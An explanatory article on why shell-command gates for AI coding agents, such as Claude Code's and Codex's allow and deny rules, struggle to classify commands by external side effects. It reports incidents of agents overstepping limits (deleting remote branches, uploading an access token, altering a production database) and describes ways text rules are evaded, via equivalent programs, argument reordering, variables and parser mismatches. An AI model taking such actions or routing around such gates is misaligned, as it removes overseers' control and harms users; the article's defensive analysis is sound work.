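# Limits of classifying agent shell commands by their external side effects

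## How an agent's command is checked, and what the shell then does to it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. Many agents, especially those that write programs, act mostly through a shell, the program on a Unix-like computer that reads lines of text and starts other programs accordingly. A shell command may compile a project or search a folder, but it may also delete a database on a remote server. Developers therefore add a *command gate* to the agent's software, between the model and the shell. The gate allows a proposed command, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval.

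One natural way to decide is to ask whether the command would touch anything beyond the agent's own working files. If it would not, let it run; if it would, stop and look. How well a gate can answer depends on what happens between the text and the effect, and quite a lot happens. Take this line, which an agent might write on any working day:

`git fetch; make test | tee log.txt`

The first part of the command uses Git, a version-control program, to collect new work from another copy of the project. The rest runs the project's tests, shows their output and saves a copy of it to a file. The command's text determines only some of what it will do, even though nothing in it looks suspicious.

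### From the model to the gate

A model cannot run anything itself. Anthropic's *bash tool* connects the company's Claude models to a shell. The model replies with a command, and the developer's application runs it and returns the output to the model as text. The gate is part of the application, so it can examine the command before the shell receives it.

The application also keeps one process of Bash, a widely used Unix shell, running between commands, so the working directory, variables and any new files persist. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, runs each command in a separate process, but a change of directory carries over if the command that made it ran in the foreground, succeeded, and ended inside the project or another permitted directory. Under either design, `tee log.txt` can write to different files at different times, because `log.txt` refers to the file of that name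 in the shell's current directory.

Claude Code compares the command with rules that determine whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Anthropic says that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt can therefore change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits.

### What counts as an external side effect

A command has an *external side effect* if running it contacts the network or changes files, services or accounts outside the agent's workspace. The *workspace* is the directory tree the user has given the agent to work in.

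Under the definition, a gate must check separately whether a command reaches the network and whether it changes anything outside the workspace, because neither answer determines the other. Downloading a file into the workspace reaches the network but changes nothing outside the workspace. Deleting a file from the user's photo folder changes something outside the workspace without using the network. Deleting a branch from a remote server does both, and reformatting a source file in the workspace does neither.

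Network contact counts as an external side effect even when it changes nothing, because requests send information out. According to Git's documentation, a fetch by default reports to the server which commits (saved versions of the project) the local copy already has, so that the server can send less. This is harmless in almost every case, but an outgoing request can also contain a password, and a gate that allows everything resembling a download will not stop that request.

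The boundary between inside and outside is partly a matter of choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about a setting in which a language model approves actions in place of the user, describes a boundary much like the one above. By default, the model treats only the git repository in use as trusted, and users can add the cloud storage, source-control organisations and internal services they regard as their own. Edits to files inside the project don't need the model's approval, because users can review them through version control.

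That reasoning is sound for edits to files that version control already tracks. It is weaker for a day's work that nobody has committed yet. If an agent deletes that work, the user loses it even though the command had no external side effect. `git fetch` does have an external side effect, but hardly anyone minds it. "External" is therefore an imperfect stand-in for "dangerous", even if a gate can reliably detect external side effects.

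### What the shell does with the text

Once the gate allows a command, the shell processes it. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024) sets out the rules for this in POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems. GNU's *Shell Operation* gives a shorter account for Bash. Both divide the work into seven steps, from reading the input to collecting the result. In the steps between, the command's effect can begin to differ from what its text suggests.

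The shell first splits the line into tokens, which are words and operators. An unquoted space ends a word, while characters such as `;` and `|` form operators. The example yields eight tokens, six of them words. The shell does not substitute any values at this stage, and quotation marks stay in the token.

The shell also expands aliases during this step. An alias is a stored abbreviation. When the first word of a command matches one, the shell substitutes the stored text and continues reading as though that text had been there from the start. GNU's *Aliases* gives the example of `ls`, which lists files, as an alias for `ls -F`, the same program with an option. The replacement may contain any valid shell input, including operators, so one word can turn into several commands. This probably matters less for agents than it might, because Bash ignores aliases in a non-interactive shell unless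 something turns them on, and under POSIX a newly started shell does not inherit them from another.

Next, the shell parses the tokens into commands. A pipe binds more tightly than a semicolon, so the shell parses the example as `git fetch` followed by the pipeline `make test | tee log.txt`.

Then comes *shell expansion*, the rewriting of variables, wildcards, quotes and nested commands that a shell does before it starts a program. The Open Group fixes the order:

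1. Working from left to right, the shell replaces a leading tilde with a home directory, variables with their values, nested commands with their output, and arithmetic with its result.
2. It splits the unquoted results into separate words, normally at spaces, tabs and newlines.
3. It replaces wildcard patterns with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks.

Suppose the variable `files` holds the text `a.txt b.txt`, the current directory contains `notes.md` and `todo.md`, and the agent writes `wc -l $files *.md` to count lines. The gate reads four words (`wc`, `-l`, `$files` and `*.md`), but the shell expands the last two, so the program receives six strings: `wc`, `-l`, `a.txt`, `b.txt`, `notes.md` and `todo.md`. If the agent had put double quotes around `$files`, the shell would not have split the text and would have passed `a.txt b.txt` as one filename, which probably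 doesn't exist.

With nested commands, which the standard calls command substitution, the shell runs one command to finish writing another. The standard gives the example `${x:-$(ls)}`, which stands for the value of `x` if it has one, and otherwise for the output of `ls`. The shell runs `ls` only in the second case, so whether a program starts can depend on the value of a variable. Getting the exact final text of such a command requires either running part of it or predicting the output.

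The shell expands the words in a command just before running that command, not when it parses the line. In `make; wc -l *.txt`, the shell runs `make` before it expands `*.txt`, so the wildcard also matches any text files that `make` has just created. The second command's argument list therefore does not exist yet when the gate reads the line.

In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without prompting the user. It does prompt when one of these commands includes an unquoted wildcard and the program has options for writing files or running other programs, because the shell might expand the wildcard into such an option.

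After expansion, the shell carries out redirections. In `make test > log.txt`, it opens `log.txt` before `make` starts, emptying the file if it already exists, and doesn't pass the `>` or the filename to `make`. In the running example, `tee` receives `log.txt` as an ordinary argument and opens the file itself. The resulting file may be the same, but a gate has to check both redirections and command arguments for writes.

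The shell determines which program a name refers to only at this point. If the name contains a slash, the shell treats it as a file path and does not search for it. Otherwise, the shell tries, in order, its special built-in commands, functions, a further group of utilities that it finds without searching directories, and the directories listed in the `PATH` variable.

A shell function is a named block of commands, which people mostly define to save typing. The shell stores the block unexpanded and expands it at every call, using the variables' current values. The shell looks for a function before it searches `PATH`, so what `git` runs depends on the functions and the `PATH` in force at that moment. On nearly every machine it will be the ordinary Git, but the command text does not guarantee this.

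In a pipe, the shell connects the standard output of the command on the left to the standard input of the command on the right, so `tee` reads what `make` prints. A gate can detect this connection in the text, but not the data that will pass through it. A pipe also affects what the agent learns afterwards, because a pipeline's exit status, the number that signals success or failure, is by default that of its last command. If the tests fail but `tee` writes the file, the whole line counts as a success.

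### From arguments to effects

To start a program, the shell makes a *system call*, a request to the operating system's kernel. Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* lists three inputs for this call: the path of the program file, an array of argument strings, and an array of environment strings, which usually pair a name with a value. For the last command in the example, the argument array has two entries, `tee` and `log.txt`. The semicolon and the pipe are gone, as quotes and wildcards would be in other commands.

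Programs make more system calls to open files, connect to servers and start other programs, and external side effects happen through these calls. `make`, for instance, starts programs that don't appear in the command the gate checked. Sandboxes set their limits at the system call level, where each request already specifies a definite file or address.

The gate reads the command's text before the shell processes it. The shell then builds the program's argument list and environment from that text and the state of the machine. For plain commands, which are common, the arguments match the text word for word. If a command contains a wildcard, the gate cannot determine what it will expand to without reading the directory, and earlier commands on the same line may still change that directory before the shell expands the wildcard.

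### What the example does

The three commands in the running example differ in how much a reader needs to know in order to predict them.

`tee log.txt` is the easy case. The Open Group's *tee* (2024) specifies that the program copies its input to its output and to the files given as arguments. The command text includes the file's name, and a gate that tracks the current directory can supply the missing directory.

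The command `git fetch` names no server or file, so the reader has to know what Git does. It downloads new commits, updates the local record of where the remote repository's branches point, and writes a list of what it fetched to `.git/FETCH_HEAD`. By default, it then runs automatic maintenance on the local repository. It doesn't change the project's working files, so `make` will read the same files that were there when the gate decided.

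The program's name suggests which server Git is likely to contact, but the settings determine the actual one. If the command names no server, Git uses the one called `origin`, unless the user has configured another for the current branch. The repository's settings give the location of `origin`, which may be a web address or a directory on the same machine, which Git can read without using the network. Git may also fetch from the sources of any repositories nested inside this one, if the new commits require it.

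`make test` is the hard case because the command looks the same whatever its side effects are. `make`, a tool for building software, looks in the current directory for a file called the makefile, finds the entry called `test`, and runs the shell commands listed under it, known as the recipe. GNU (2023) warns users that `make` "does not know anything about how the recipes work". The recipe might run forty small tests in memory and stop, or it might start a database, download packages or post the results to a website. All of these are ordinary things for a test suite to do.

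| Command | Reaches the network? | Changes anything outside the workspace? | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tee log.txt` | No | No, if the current directory is in the workspace | The text and the current directory |
| `git fetch` | Usually; not if the remote is a local directory | No, if the repository's `.git` directory is in the workspace | Knowledge of Git and the repository's settings |
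| `make test` | Depends on the recipe | Depends on the recipe | The makefile and the programs it starts |

A gate has to allow or block the whole line, and safe commands in it don't offset a risky one. If the gate blocks everything that reaches the network, it blocks this line because of `git fetch`, the command that would worry a programmer least. If it blocks only changes outside the workspace, it can clear two of the three commands, but the text gives it no basis for clearing the third.

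### Why an agent would propose a harmful command

Anthropic lists four reasons, and its engineers keep an internal log of incidents to go with them.

The agent may be mistaken about what it is acting on, for example by taking a shared resource for a test resource, or somebody else's branch for its own. In one case adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

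An agent may also be overeager, meaning that it understands the task but goes further than the user would have approved, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic describes three past incidents of this kind. One agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal cluster, and a third attempted to alter the structure of a production database. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like competent problem-solving.

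A third reason is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent reads and obeys them. Lastly, the model may be *misaligned*, pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment.

Anthropic points out that the remedy at the gate is to block the command, whatever the agent's reason for issuing it. The reason still matters when judging a gate. An agent that errs or overreaches has no motive to disguise what it is doing, and its commands will mostly look like ordinary ones. An attacker who plants instructions can word commands to get past the gate, and so could a misaligned model. A good record against accidents is therefore poor evidence that a gate will stop deliberate attempts.

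The three overeager incidents support asking about external side effects. They involved remote branches, a computing cluster and a production database, all of which lie outside any ordinary workspace. A gate that could reliably detect external effects would have flagged all three, but it would also have flagged every routine `git fetch`.

### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

This trade-off is between the *false-negative rate*, the share of dangerous commands that a check lets through, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless commands that it blocks.

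false-negative rate = dangerous commands allowed ÷ all dangerous commands

false-positive rate = harmless commands blocked ÷ all harmless commands

A gate can eliminate false negatives by blocking everything or false positives by allowing everything, but reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic published figures that show this trade-off in the working system where a model approves actions. A fast first stage, instructed to lean towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls made during Anthropic employees' work. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged calls and cut that figure to 0.4%, but it also raised the false-negative rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

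The complete system missed 17% of real overeager actions, or nine of 52. Anthropic had only 52 examples because an agent must first attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone must notice. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The two rates also have different denominators, so a gate with a low false-positive rate can still block many harmless commands. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that a gate has a false-negative rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Out of 100,000 commands, 100 are dangerous, and the gate blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about five in six of the commands it blocks are harmless.

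## Matching the command text against allow and deny rules

The simplest command gate compares each proposed command with prewritten patterns. An *allow rule* lets a matching command run, an *ask rule* sends it to a person for approval, and a *deny rule* blocks it. A set of deny rules, called a *denylist*, blocks only commands that match one of its patterns.

This kind of gate checks a command's text without working out what the command will do. The person who writes a deny rule for `git push` knows that pushing sends commits to a remote server, but the rule contains only the text to match. How well the gate works depends on how reliably that text indicates the effect.

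### How Claude Code compares a command with its rules

In Claude Code, a rule for shell commands is the word `Bash` followed by a pattern in parentheses. A pattern without an asterisk matches one exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git log *)` covers `git log` with any options and arguments.

Small differences in a pattern can change which commands it matches. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls` with or without arguments. `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also matches `lsof`, a different program. An asterisk in the middle is riskier. Somebody might write the allow rule `Bash(git * main)` for one harmless command, but it matches every git subcommand when the line ends in `main`. Claude Code warns about such a rule at startup.

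Claude Code splits a command into subcommands before comparing it with the user's rules. Anthropic's documentation lists the operators at which it splits, including `;`, `&&` and `|`, so `git fetch; make test | tee log.txt` becomes three subcommands. If the user has allow rules for `git fetch`, `make test` and `tee`, the line runs without a prompt, provided the user's file rules permit a write to `log.txt`. If the user deletes the rule for `make test`, Claude Code prompts in manual mode because the other two rules don't cover that subcommand.

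Claude Code also strips *wrappers*, which are programs such as `timeout` that run another command. An allow rule for `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, therefore covers `timeout 30 npm test`. Users can't change the list of wrappers.

A deny or ask rule still matches a command when variable assignments come before it, but an allow rule does so only if Anthropic considers those variables safe. This caution makes sense because a variable such as `PATH` can change which program a name refers to.

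Claude Code also leans towards refusal when it matches compound commands. Allow rules approve a compound command only if they cover every subcommand, while a deny or ask rule applies if it matches any one of them, including those inside nested commands and loops. If Claude Code can't parse a line, it doesn't split the line into subcommands for allow rules, so an allow rule that covers only part of the line won't approve it.

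When several rules match the same command, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A more specific pattern gets no priority. If a user denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud command-line tool, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, has no effect.

Checking deny rules first makes a list easy to reason about, because no allow rule can permit a command that a deny rule blocks. But it also means a user can't deny every `aws` command except one listing command. The user has to either deny the dangerous `aws` commands one by one, or drop the broad deny rule and answer prompts for whatever the allow rules don't cover.

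Many allow rules are ones Claude Code saved when a user approved a command and chose not to be asked again. For a compound command, it saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five rules. Approving `git status && npm test` this way saves a rule for `npm test` but not for `git status`, which only reads and so needed no approval.

Claude Code checks the file to which the shell sends a command's output separately from the rule for the command. In `make test > log.txt`, it checks `log.txt` as though the agent had edited the file directly, and it does the same for files named in a `tee` command. It also checks whether the file is inside the agent's working directories, which comes close to testing for an external side effect because it determines where the write will land. However, this covers only files named in the command text, not files that a script opens by itself.

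### How Codex compares arguments

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature that matches commands more strictly. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which labels the feature experimental, each rule holds a list of words, and a command matches if its argument list begins with exactly those words. The list `gh`, `pr`, `view` matches `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed change on the code-hosting site GitHub. The rule still matches if more options follow at the end, but not if an option comes between `pr` and `view`.

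Codex rules have no wildcards, although a rule can list alternatives for a position in the command, such as `view` or `list`. A rule for `ls` therefore can't match `lsof` by accident, and no asterisk can let an unforeseen subcommand through. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, which gives the same result as Claude Code's rule order.

The two agents differ more in how they handle complicated lines. Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It checks the three commands in `git fetch; make test | tee log.txt` separately, so an allow rule for `make test` alone doesn't clear the line. It doesn't split `make test > log.txt`, which contains a redirection, or `wc -l *.txt`, which contains a wildcard the shell hasn't yet expanded. Codex treats each of those as a single call to the shell with the whole script as one argument,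 so an allow rule for `make test` doesn't cover `make test > log.txt`. Claude Code would match the command and check the file. Codex is less likely to misread a script, but it leaves many ordinary commands outside its allow rules.

Codex normally runs commands in a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can touch. A command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox and without a prompt, so an overly broad rule removes both protections.

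Codex helps catch badly written rules by letting a rule's author attach examples of commands that should or shouldn't match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, but they only catch mistakes involving commands the author thought of. Few other systems seem to guard against badly written rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and concludes that their enforcement mechanisms all assume an honest policy author and don't address the author's mistakes.

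### A rule meant to hold `curl` to one site

Anthropic's documentation warns that patterns which try to constrain a command's arguments are fragile. For example, the program `curl` sends requests to web addresses, and a user who wants to restrict it to GitHub might write `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`. According to the documentation, this pattern doesn't match requests that reach GitHub with an option before the address, over the encrypted protocol `https`, through a redirect from another site, or with the address stored in a variable.

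If an allow rule fails to match a command it should cover, the user has to approve the command manually, which is only a nuisance. The same gap in a deny rule would be a false negative, because the rule would miss a command it should block.

The four failures have different causes, and some are harder to fix than others. `curl` accepts its options and address in any order, but the pattern allows only one. A gate that parsed `curl`'s arguments could handle any order, and it could also treat the two protocols alike. The variable is harder to handle because the shell inserts the address only after the gate has compared the command with the pattern, though a gate can sometimes follow an assignment on the same line. A gate can't determine a redirect's destination from the command text, because the other site's server chooses it when it responds, after the command has started running.

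Anthropic's suggested alternatives mostly move the decision away from the command text. A user can deny `curl` and similar programs and let the agent fetch pages through a separate tool, whose rules check only the site's name. That tool receives the address as a single field, so word order and shell expansion no longer matter. This doesn't cut off the network by itself, because any networking program the shell is still allowed to run can reach other sites. A developer can also write a *hook*, a program that inspects each command before it runs. If a restriction must hold, Anthropic advises also using the sandbox to limit network destinations.

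According to the documentation, a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the same program can be started by a command that the pattern doesn't match. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reports a 2026 survey in which the security company Adversa AI could defeat the text guards of ten out of eleven open-source agents, because the guards and the shell interpret the same text differently.

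### How complete real denylists are

Even perfect matching would leave a gap, because different programs can do the same thing. Chen and Lin (2026) measured the size of this gap in *One Goal, Many Commands*. They assumed that every gate applies its rules perfectly, so their results concern only what people put on their lists.

We can call a list incomplete only if we know what its author was trying to block. Chen and Lin inferred that intent from the effects of the listed commands. They define an *operation* as a change to some part of the computer's state, such as its file system. If *s* is the state before a command runs and *s′* is the state afterwards, the command performs operation *o* when *s′* = *o*(*s*). Two programs that work differently inside perform the same operation if they make the same change.

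A denylist blocks an operation if it refuses at least one command that performs it. The block is complete if the list refuses every command on the machine that performs the operation, and incomplete otherwise. An operation the list doesn't block at all doesn't count against the list, since its author probably didn't want to block it.

One of the lists, from a GitHub project, has six rules. Each blocks a common program for displaying or searching text, such as `cat` or `grep`, when the command includes a name containing `.env`. Files with such names hold settings, often including passwords. Each rule blocks one way of printing these files, so Chen and Lin infer that the author wanted to stop the agent from printing them. The list is incomplete because other programs on an ordinary Linux machine can also print a file.

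Finding those other programs by hand would take a long time, so Chen and Lin built ShellSieve, which goes through the programs on a standard installation of Debian Linux. For each program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the manual and proposes arguments that might make the program perform one of seven file operations without a pipe or a second command.

ShellSieve then runs the proposal in a sandbox, on new files that contain marker text, and checks whether the expected change occurred. If it didn't, the model receives the error message and may revise its proposal, up to five times. Only proposals that pass the check count, so the model can't inflate the results by proposing abilities that a program lacks. Chen and Lin decided against using a second model as the judge because it would be prone to the same errors as the first.

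ShellSieve puts the commands on each denylist through the same procedure, and then looks for unlisted programs that perform an operation the list blocks. Chen and Lin applied it to 1,709 denylists from public GitHub repositories, with 13,332 rules in all. A thousand of the lists were for Claude Code, 573 for the open-source agent OpenCode and 136 for Codex. For each operation, they calculated:

share incomplete = denylists that block the operation incompletely ÷ all denylists that block it

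The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation, and stayed above 46.2% for each of the three agents taken separately. Chen and Lin also grouped the projects by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and the share was at least 44.4% in every group. The most popular projects had the lowest share for four of the seven operations, but only eleven lists came from those projects, so this is weak evidence that well-known projects write better lists.

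The number of commands an author would have to add to complete a list also depends heavily on the operation.

| Operation | What ShellSieve checks after the run | Commands to add, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The marker text appears in the output | 217 |
| Create a file | Something now exists at the path | 98 |
| Write to a file | The marker text is in the file | 97 |
| Delete a file | Nothing exists at the path any more | 54 |
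| Copy a file | The second path holds the same content | 39 |
| Change owner or group | The file has the new owner or group | 11 |
| Change permissions | The file has the new permissions | 3 |

Someone writing a deny list could plausibly finish the rules against permission changes in an afternoon, but nobody will maintain the 217 additional rules needed to block file reads. That count is for one standard Debian system, before a developer has installed anything. To cover every command that can perform the operations a deny list already tries to block, its author would have to add 180 commands on average and 603 in the worst case.

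### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. The first is that denylist authors don't know the missing commands exist. If so, little-used programs should be missing more often, and by and large they were. Chen and Lin ranked programs by popularity among Debian users and found that less popular programs were more likely to get past some denylist. For deletion, popularity made almost no difference.

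Chen and Lin's second explanation is that a list's author may have left out a program with many uses to keep it available for the harmless ones. Programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for those that could perform only one. Chen and Lin count this as support, but it doesn't show that anyone left the programs out on purpose. A program that can do more things has more chances to do something that a given list blocks, and that alone would produce a difference in this direction.

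They rejected the third explanation, that a program's apparent purpose hides its dangerous ability. They judged apparent purpose from the TLDR pages, which are short summaries of what people commonly do with each program. Among programs whose summary mentioned the operation, 40.1% could get past a list that blocked it, compared with 5.7% of the rest.

Many omitted abilities are therefore publicly documented. But the comparison is weaker evidence against hidden abilities than it appears from the two percentages, because most programs whose summary doesn't mention deleting files can't delete them. These programs lower the second percentage no matter how many hidden abilities the others have.

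### What the incomplete lists mean for a command gate

The shares Chen and Lin report are lower bounds, because ShellSieve can find only what its model proposes.

Chen and Lin's study covers seven file operations. It leaves out network operations because testing them would have required simulated servers, so it doesn't measure how well denylists stop an agent from sending data out. It also doesn't distinguish files inside the workspace from files outside it. Reading a local file, the operation with the longest list of missing commands, isn't an external side effect, although what the agent reads may later leave the machine.

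The definition of an incomplete list is also demanding, because a list missing one command counts the same as a list missing two hundred. A rule that refuses only forced deletion of whole directories would count as an attempt to block file deletion in general, even if its author only wanted to guard against the worst case.

Chen and Lin assume a determined attacker who has read the denylist and can dictate the agent's commands. Such an attacker needs only one missing command, so the share of incomplete lists they report is a serious problem. But an agent that has merely misunderstood its task will mostly use familiar commands, and the ignorance result suggests that people who write denylists tend to remember those. The share of incomplete lists is therefore a poor guide to how many accidents a denylist lets through. Nobody appears to have measured that directly.

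### Intentions that don't fit a pattern

Even a complete list of commands can't express everything its author wants. Users of Claude Code often write plain-language instructions for the model in a file called CLAUDE.md. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined how many of the security instructions in 481 such files from public repositories Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. A language model sorted the instructions, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

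Only about 4% to 16% of the security instructions the search found had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the instruction. Under the strictest standard, the figure was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The search found about two thirds of the security instructions in the files, so these figures don't cover the rest.

An instruction not to run a particular command is easy to turn into a deny rule. "Never commit secrets" is not, because a pattern can match `git commit` but not the contents of the commit. Other instructions depend on circumstances. One of Yan's examples permits `npm publish`, which releases a software package to the public, only when a release is due. A deny rule would block the command every time, and an ask rule would prompt for approval every time, even when a release is due.

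The ask rule for `npm publish` in that last case gets no credit under the strict standard, which seems severe. The rule puts each attempt in front of a person who presumably knows whether a release is due, and most developers would be content with that. Yan also points out that a team may enforce an instruction by other means, such as automatic checks on the code, so an instruction without a matching control isn't necessarily unprotected.

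A pattern can easily detect a command that publishes a package, which is clearly an external side effect, but it can't detect whether the user wants the package published today.

### Why developers keep rules anyway

Rules take almost no time to run and rarely block harmless commands. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of gate on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. A set of 22 text patterns took 0.01 milliseconds per command and blocked none of the harmless ones, but it caught only 38 of the dangerous ones (17.27%). A language model acting as judge caught 67.27%, but it took about 46 milliseconds and blocked 11.25% of the harmless commands.

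If one command in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 commands the model would stop 67 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 11,200 harmless ones. Based on the test results, the patterns would stop 17 dangerous commands and no harmless ones. However, the test included only 329 harmless commands, so the patterns' true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1%.

The 17.27% catch rate is weak evidence of how many honest mistakes the patterns would catch, because nearly all the dangerous commands came from collections that imitate attacks.

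Predictability is another advantage. The same text always gets the same answer, so a developer can test a rule before relying on it, and planted instructions can't change how the rule matches. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found that twelve enforce their policies without leaving the decision to a model. They describe the guarantees of this kind of enforcement as more predictable and robust than those of AI-based guards. This is a judgement about design, since they didn't run the systems against each other. The gaps in a list are just as predictable, so anyone who can read the list can look for them.

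Teachers and companies use rules with these limits in mind. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* call deny patterns "guardrails against accidents". The instructor's own settings allow every shell command except those matching about twenty deny rules, which cover disasters such as erasing a disk or overwriting a project's shared history. The slides advise students against starting with these settings. The instructor can take this risk because everything of value is already committed and pushed to another machine.

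OpenAI (2026) describes the rules the company applies to its own engineers' use of Codex. Its examples allow commands that inspect proposed changes on GitHub or the state of a computing cluster. Like `git fetch`, these commands contact other machines but change nothing there. An allow rule records that somebody has considered that contact and accepts it. OpenAI also runs Codex in a sandbox and restricts its network access, and these limits apply even when nobody foresaw the exact command.

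## Parsing the command and looking up what each program does

To do better than text patterns, a command gate needs a parser to work out which programs a line would start and with which arguments, and a table of what those programs do with such arguments. The shell's grammar is long but public, so a developer can write a complete parser for it. The table will always have gaps because people keep writing new programs.

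### What a syntax tree adds

A parser produces a *syntax tree*, which shows how the parts of a command fit together. The tree for `git fetch; make test | tee log.txt` looks like this:

```
sequence
├── command: git fetch
└── pipeline
    ├── command: make test
    └── command: tee log.txt
```

Parsing is better than searching the text because it accounts for quotation marks. In `git commit -m "Fix parser; add tests"`, the semicolon is part of the message. A gate that split the text at every semicolon would look for a program called `add`, but the parse tree contains one command with the whole message as a single argument. Similarly, `grep "rm -rf" notes.txt` only searches a file for some words, but a deny pattern that looks for `rm -rf` anywhere in the text would block it. With a tree, the gate can check only the words in the position of a program name.

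The tree also separates redirections from arguments and marks the parts of a command that the shell will expand, such as the variable and the wildcard in `wc -l $files *.md`. It doesn't contain the variable's value or the matching filenames, but the gate can use it to distinguish this command from one whose arguments are all fixed.

### When the parser can't resolve something

A parser will eventually reach a word it can't resolve or a line it can't parse. The gate can then refuse the command, ask a person, or continue with the evidence it has.

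If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user for approval instead of treating the command as read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, because that is the limit Anthropic set for parsing.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions in the software around a model, argues that a gate should read a command differently for approval and refusal. It must read exactly to approve a command safely, since one misread character could change what runs, and broadly to refuse reliably, since a dangerous command may have an unusual form. Joshi's solution combines a strict reader, which approves a command only if it interprets every character as the shell would, with a permissive reader, which feeds the deny rules. If neither reader settles a command, it goes to a person, and the gate refuses it if nobody is there to answer.

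The strict parser can use a list of forbidden syntax or a list of permitted syntax. A permitted list is safer because if its author forgets a construct, any command using it needs the user's approval, whereas a forbidden list would let it through. But a permitted list also interrupts people over harmless commands that use unusual syntax.

Joshi's own program, Crewroom, doesn't meet this standard. A gate can fall short of it when somebody writes a reader to find a command's name and the gate later relies on that reader to approve commands, as in one of the catalogue's worked cases.

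Even if the parser is exact, the shell parses the command again. All eight coding agents tested in *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) parse a command themselves and then pass the original text to a shell, so the gate can approve something different from what runs.

### Claude Code's read-only commands

After the gate extracts the program names and arguments, it has to look up what each program does. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that normally run without a prompt, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `wc`, `diff` and the read-only forms of `git`. Users can't change the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it.

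Each entry in such a table has to take account of the program's options. In manual mode, for example, an unquoted wildcard in one of these commands causes a prompt only if the program has options that write files or run other programs. `find`, `sort`, `sed` and `git` have such options, but `ls` and `wc` don't, so `ls *.ts` and `wc -l src/*.py` run without a prompt. Somebody had to check every option of every program in the set to apply this rule.

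Two commands that are harmless separately can also be risky together. `cd` changes the current directory, and `git status` reports which files have changed. Claude Code prompts the user if a line changes to a different directory and then runs `git`. This is because git may run hooks, which are programs stored with a repository, from the new directory. Joshi sets four conditions before `git status` counts as read-only, all of which guard against git using settings or programs from a repository that nobody has checked. The entry for `git status` therefore depends on both its options and where it runs.

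Claude Code also prompts the user when a command changes directory and then redirects output, if it can't determine which directory the output file would end up in. It does the same when a command sets certain special shell variables, such as `PATH`, even if the rest of the line only reads.

Claude Code also prompts the user for reasons other than writes. `ps` lists running programs, but one of its options also prints their environment variables, which often contain passwords, so Claude Code prompts when an argument could act as that option. It also prompts when a read-only command for `docker`, a tool for managing containers, has an option that directs it to a background service other than the usual one.

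A command that only reads files can still contact the network. The clearest case is on Windows, where a file path can name another computer. When a program opens such a path, Windows contacts that computer and may send it the user's credentials. Claude Code therefore prompts for any command with a network path among its arguments, even if the command would only display a file. A "read-only" entry in a gate's lookup table covers only changes, so the gate needs a separate entry for network contact. Even then, whether a command contacts the network may depend more on the path than on the program. On a Unix machine, an ordinary-looking folder can be on a file server without its name showing it.

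### How people fill in the table

Researchers built tables like this for other purposes before coding agents existed. In *PaSh*, Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues (2020) wanted to speed up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel. This is safe only for commands that don't interfere with each other, so they sorted the standard commands into four classes.

| Class | How its commands behave | Examples | Share of POSIX commands |
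|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Treat each line of input by itself | `tr`, `cat`, `grep` | 12.7% |
| Parallelizable pure | Depend only on their input, and allow partial results to be merged | `sort`, `wc`, `head` | 8.7% |
| Non-parallelizable pure | Depend only on their input, but must process it in order | `sha1sum` | 7.3% |
| Side-effectful | Interact with the rest of the system | `env`, `cp`, `whoami` | 70.4% |

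Vasilakis and colleagues classify 58.6% of GNU Coreutils, the basic programs found on most Linux machines, as side-effectful. They count any contact with the system as a side effect, including reading the clock, so the class includes `date` and `whoami`, which prints the user's name. A gate that stopped everything in this class would be too disruptive to use. But programs in the pure classes aren't automatically safe. For example, `sort` is in one of them, yet it is among the programs for which Claude Code handles wildcards cautiously.

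A command's options can change its class. `cat` is stateless, but `cat -n` numbers lines and so has to keep a count, which makes it pure. Vasilakis and colleagues wrote a small language for recording such differences and used it to describe 47 commands in 708 lines, which took three to four hours.

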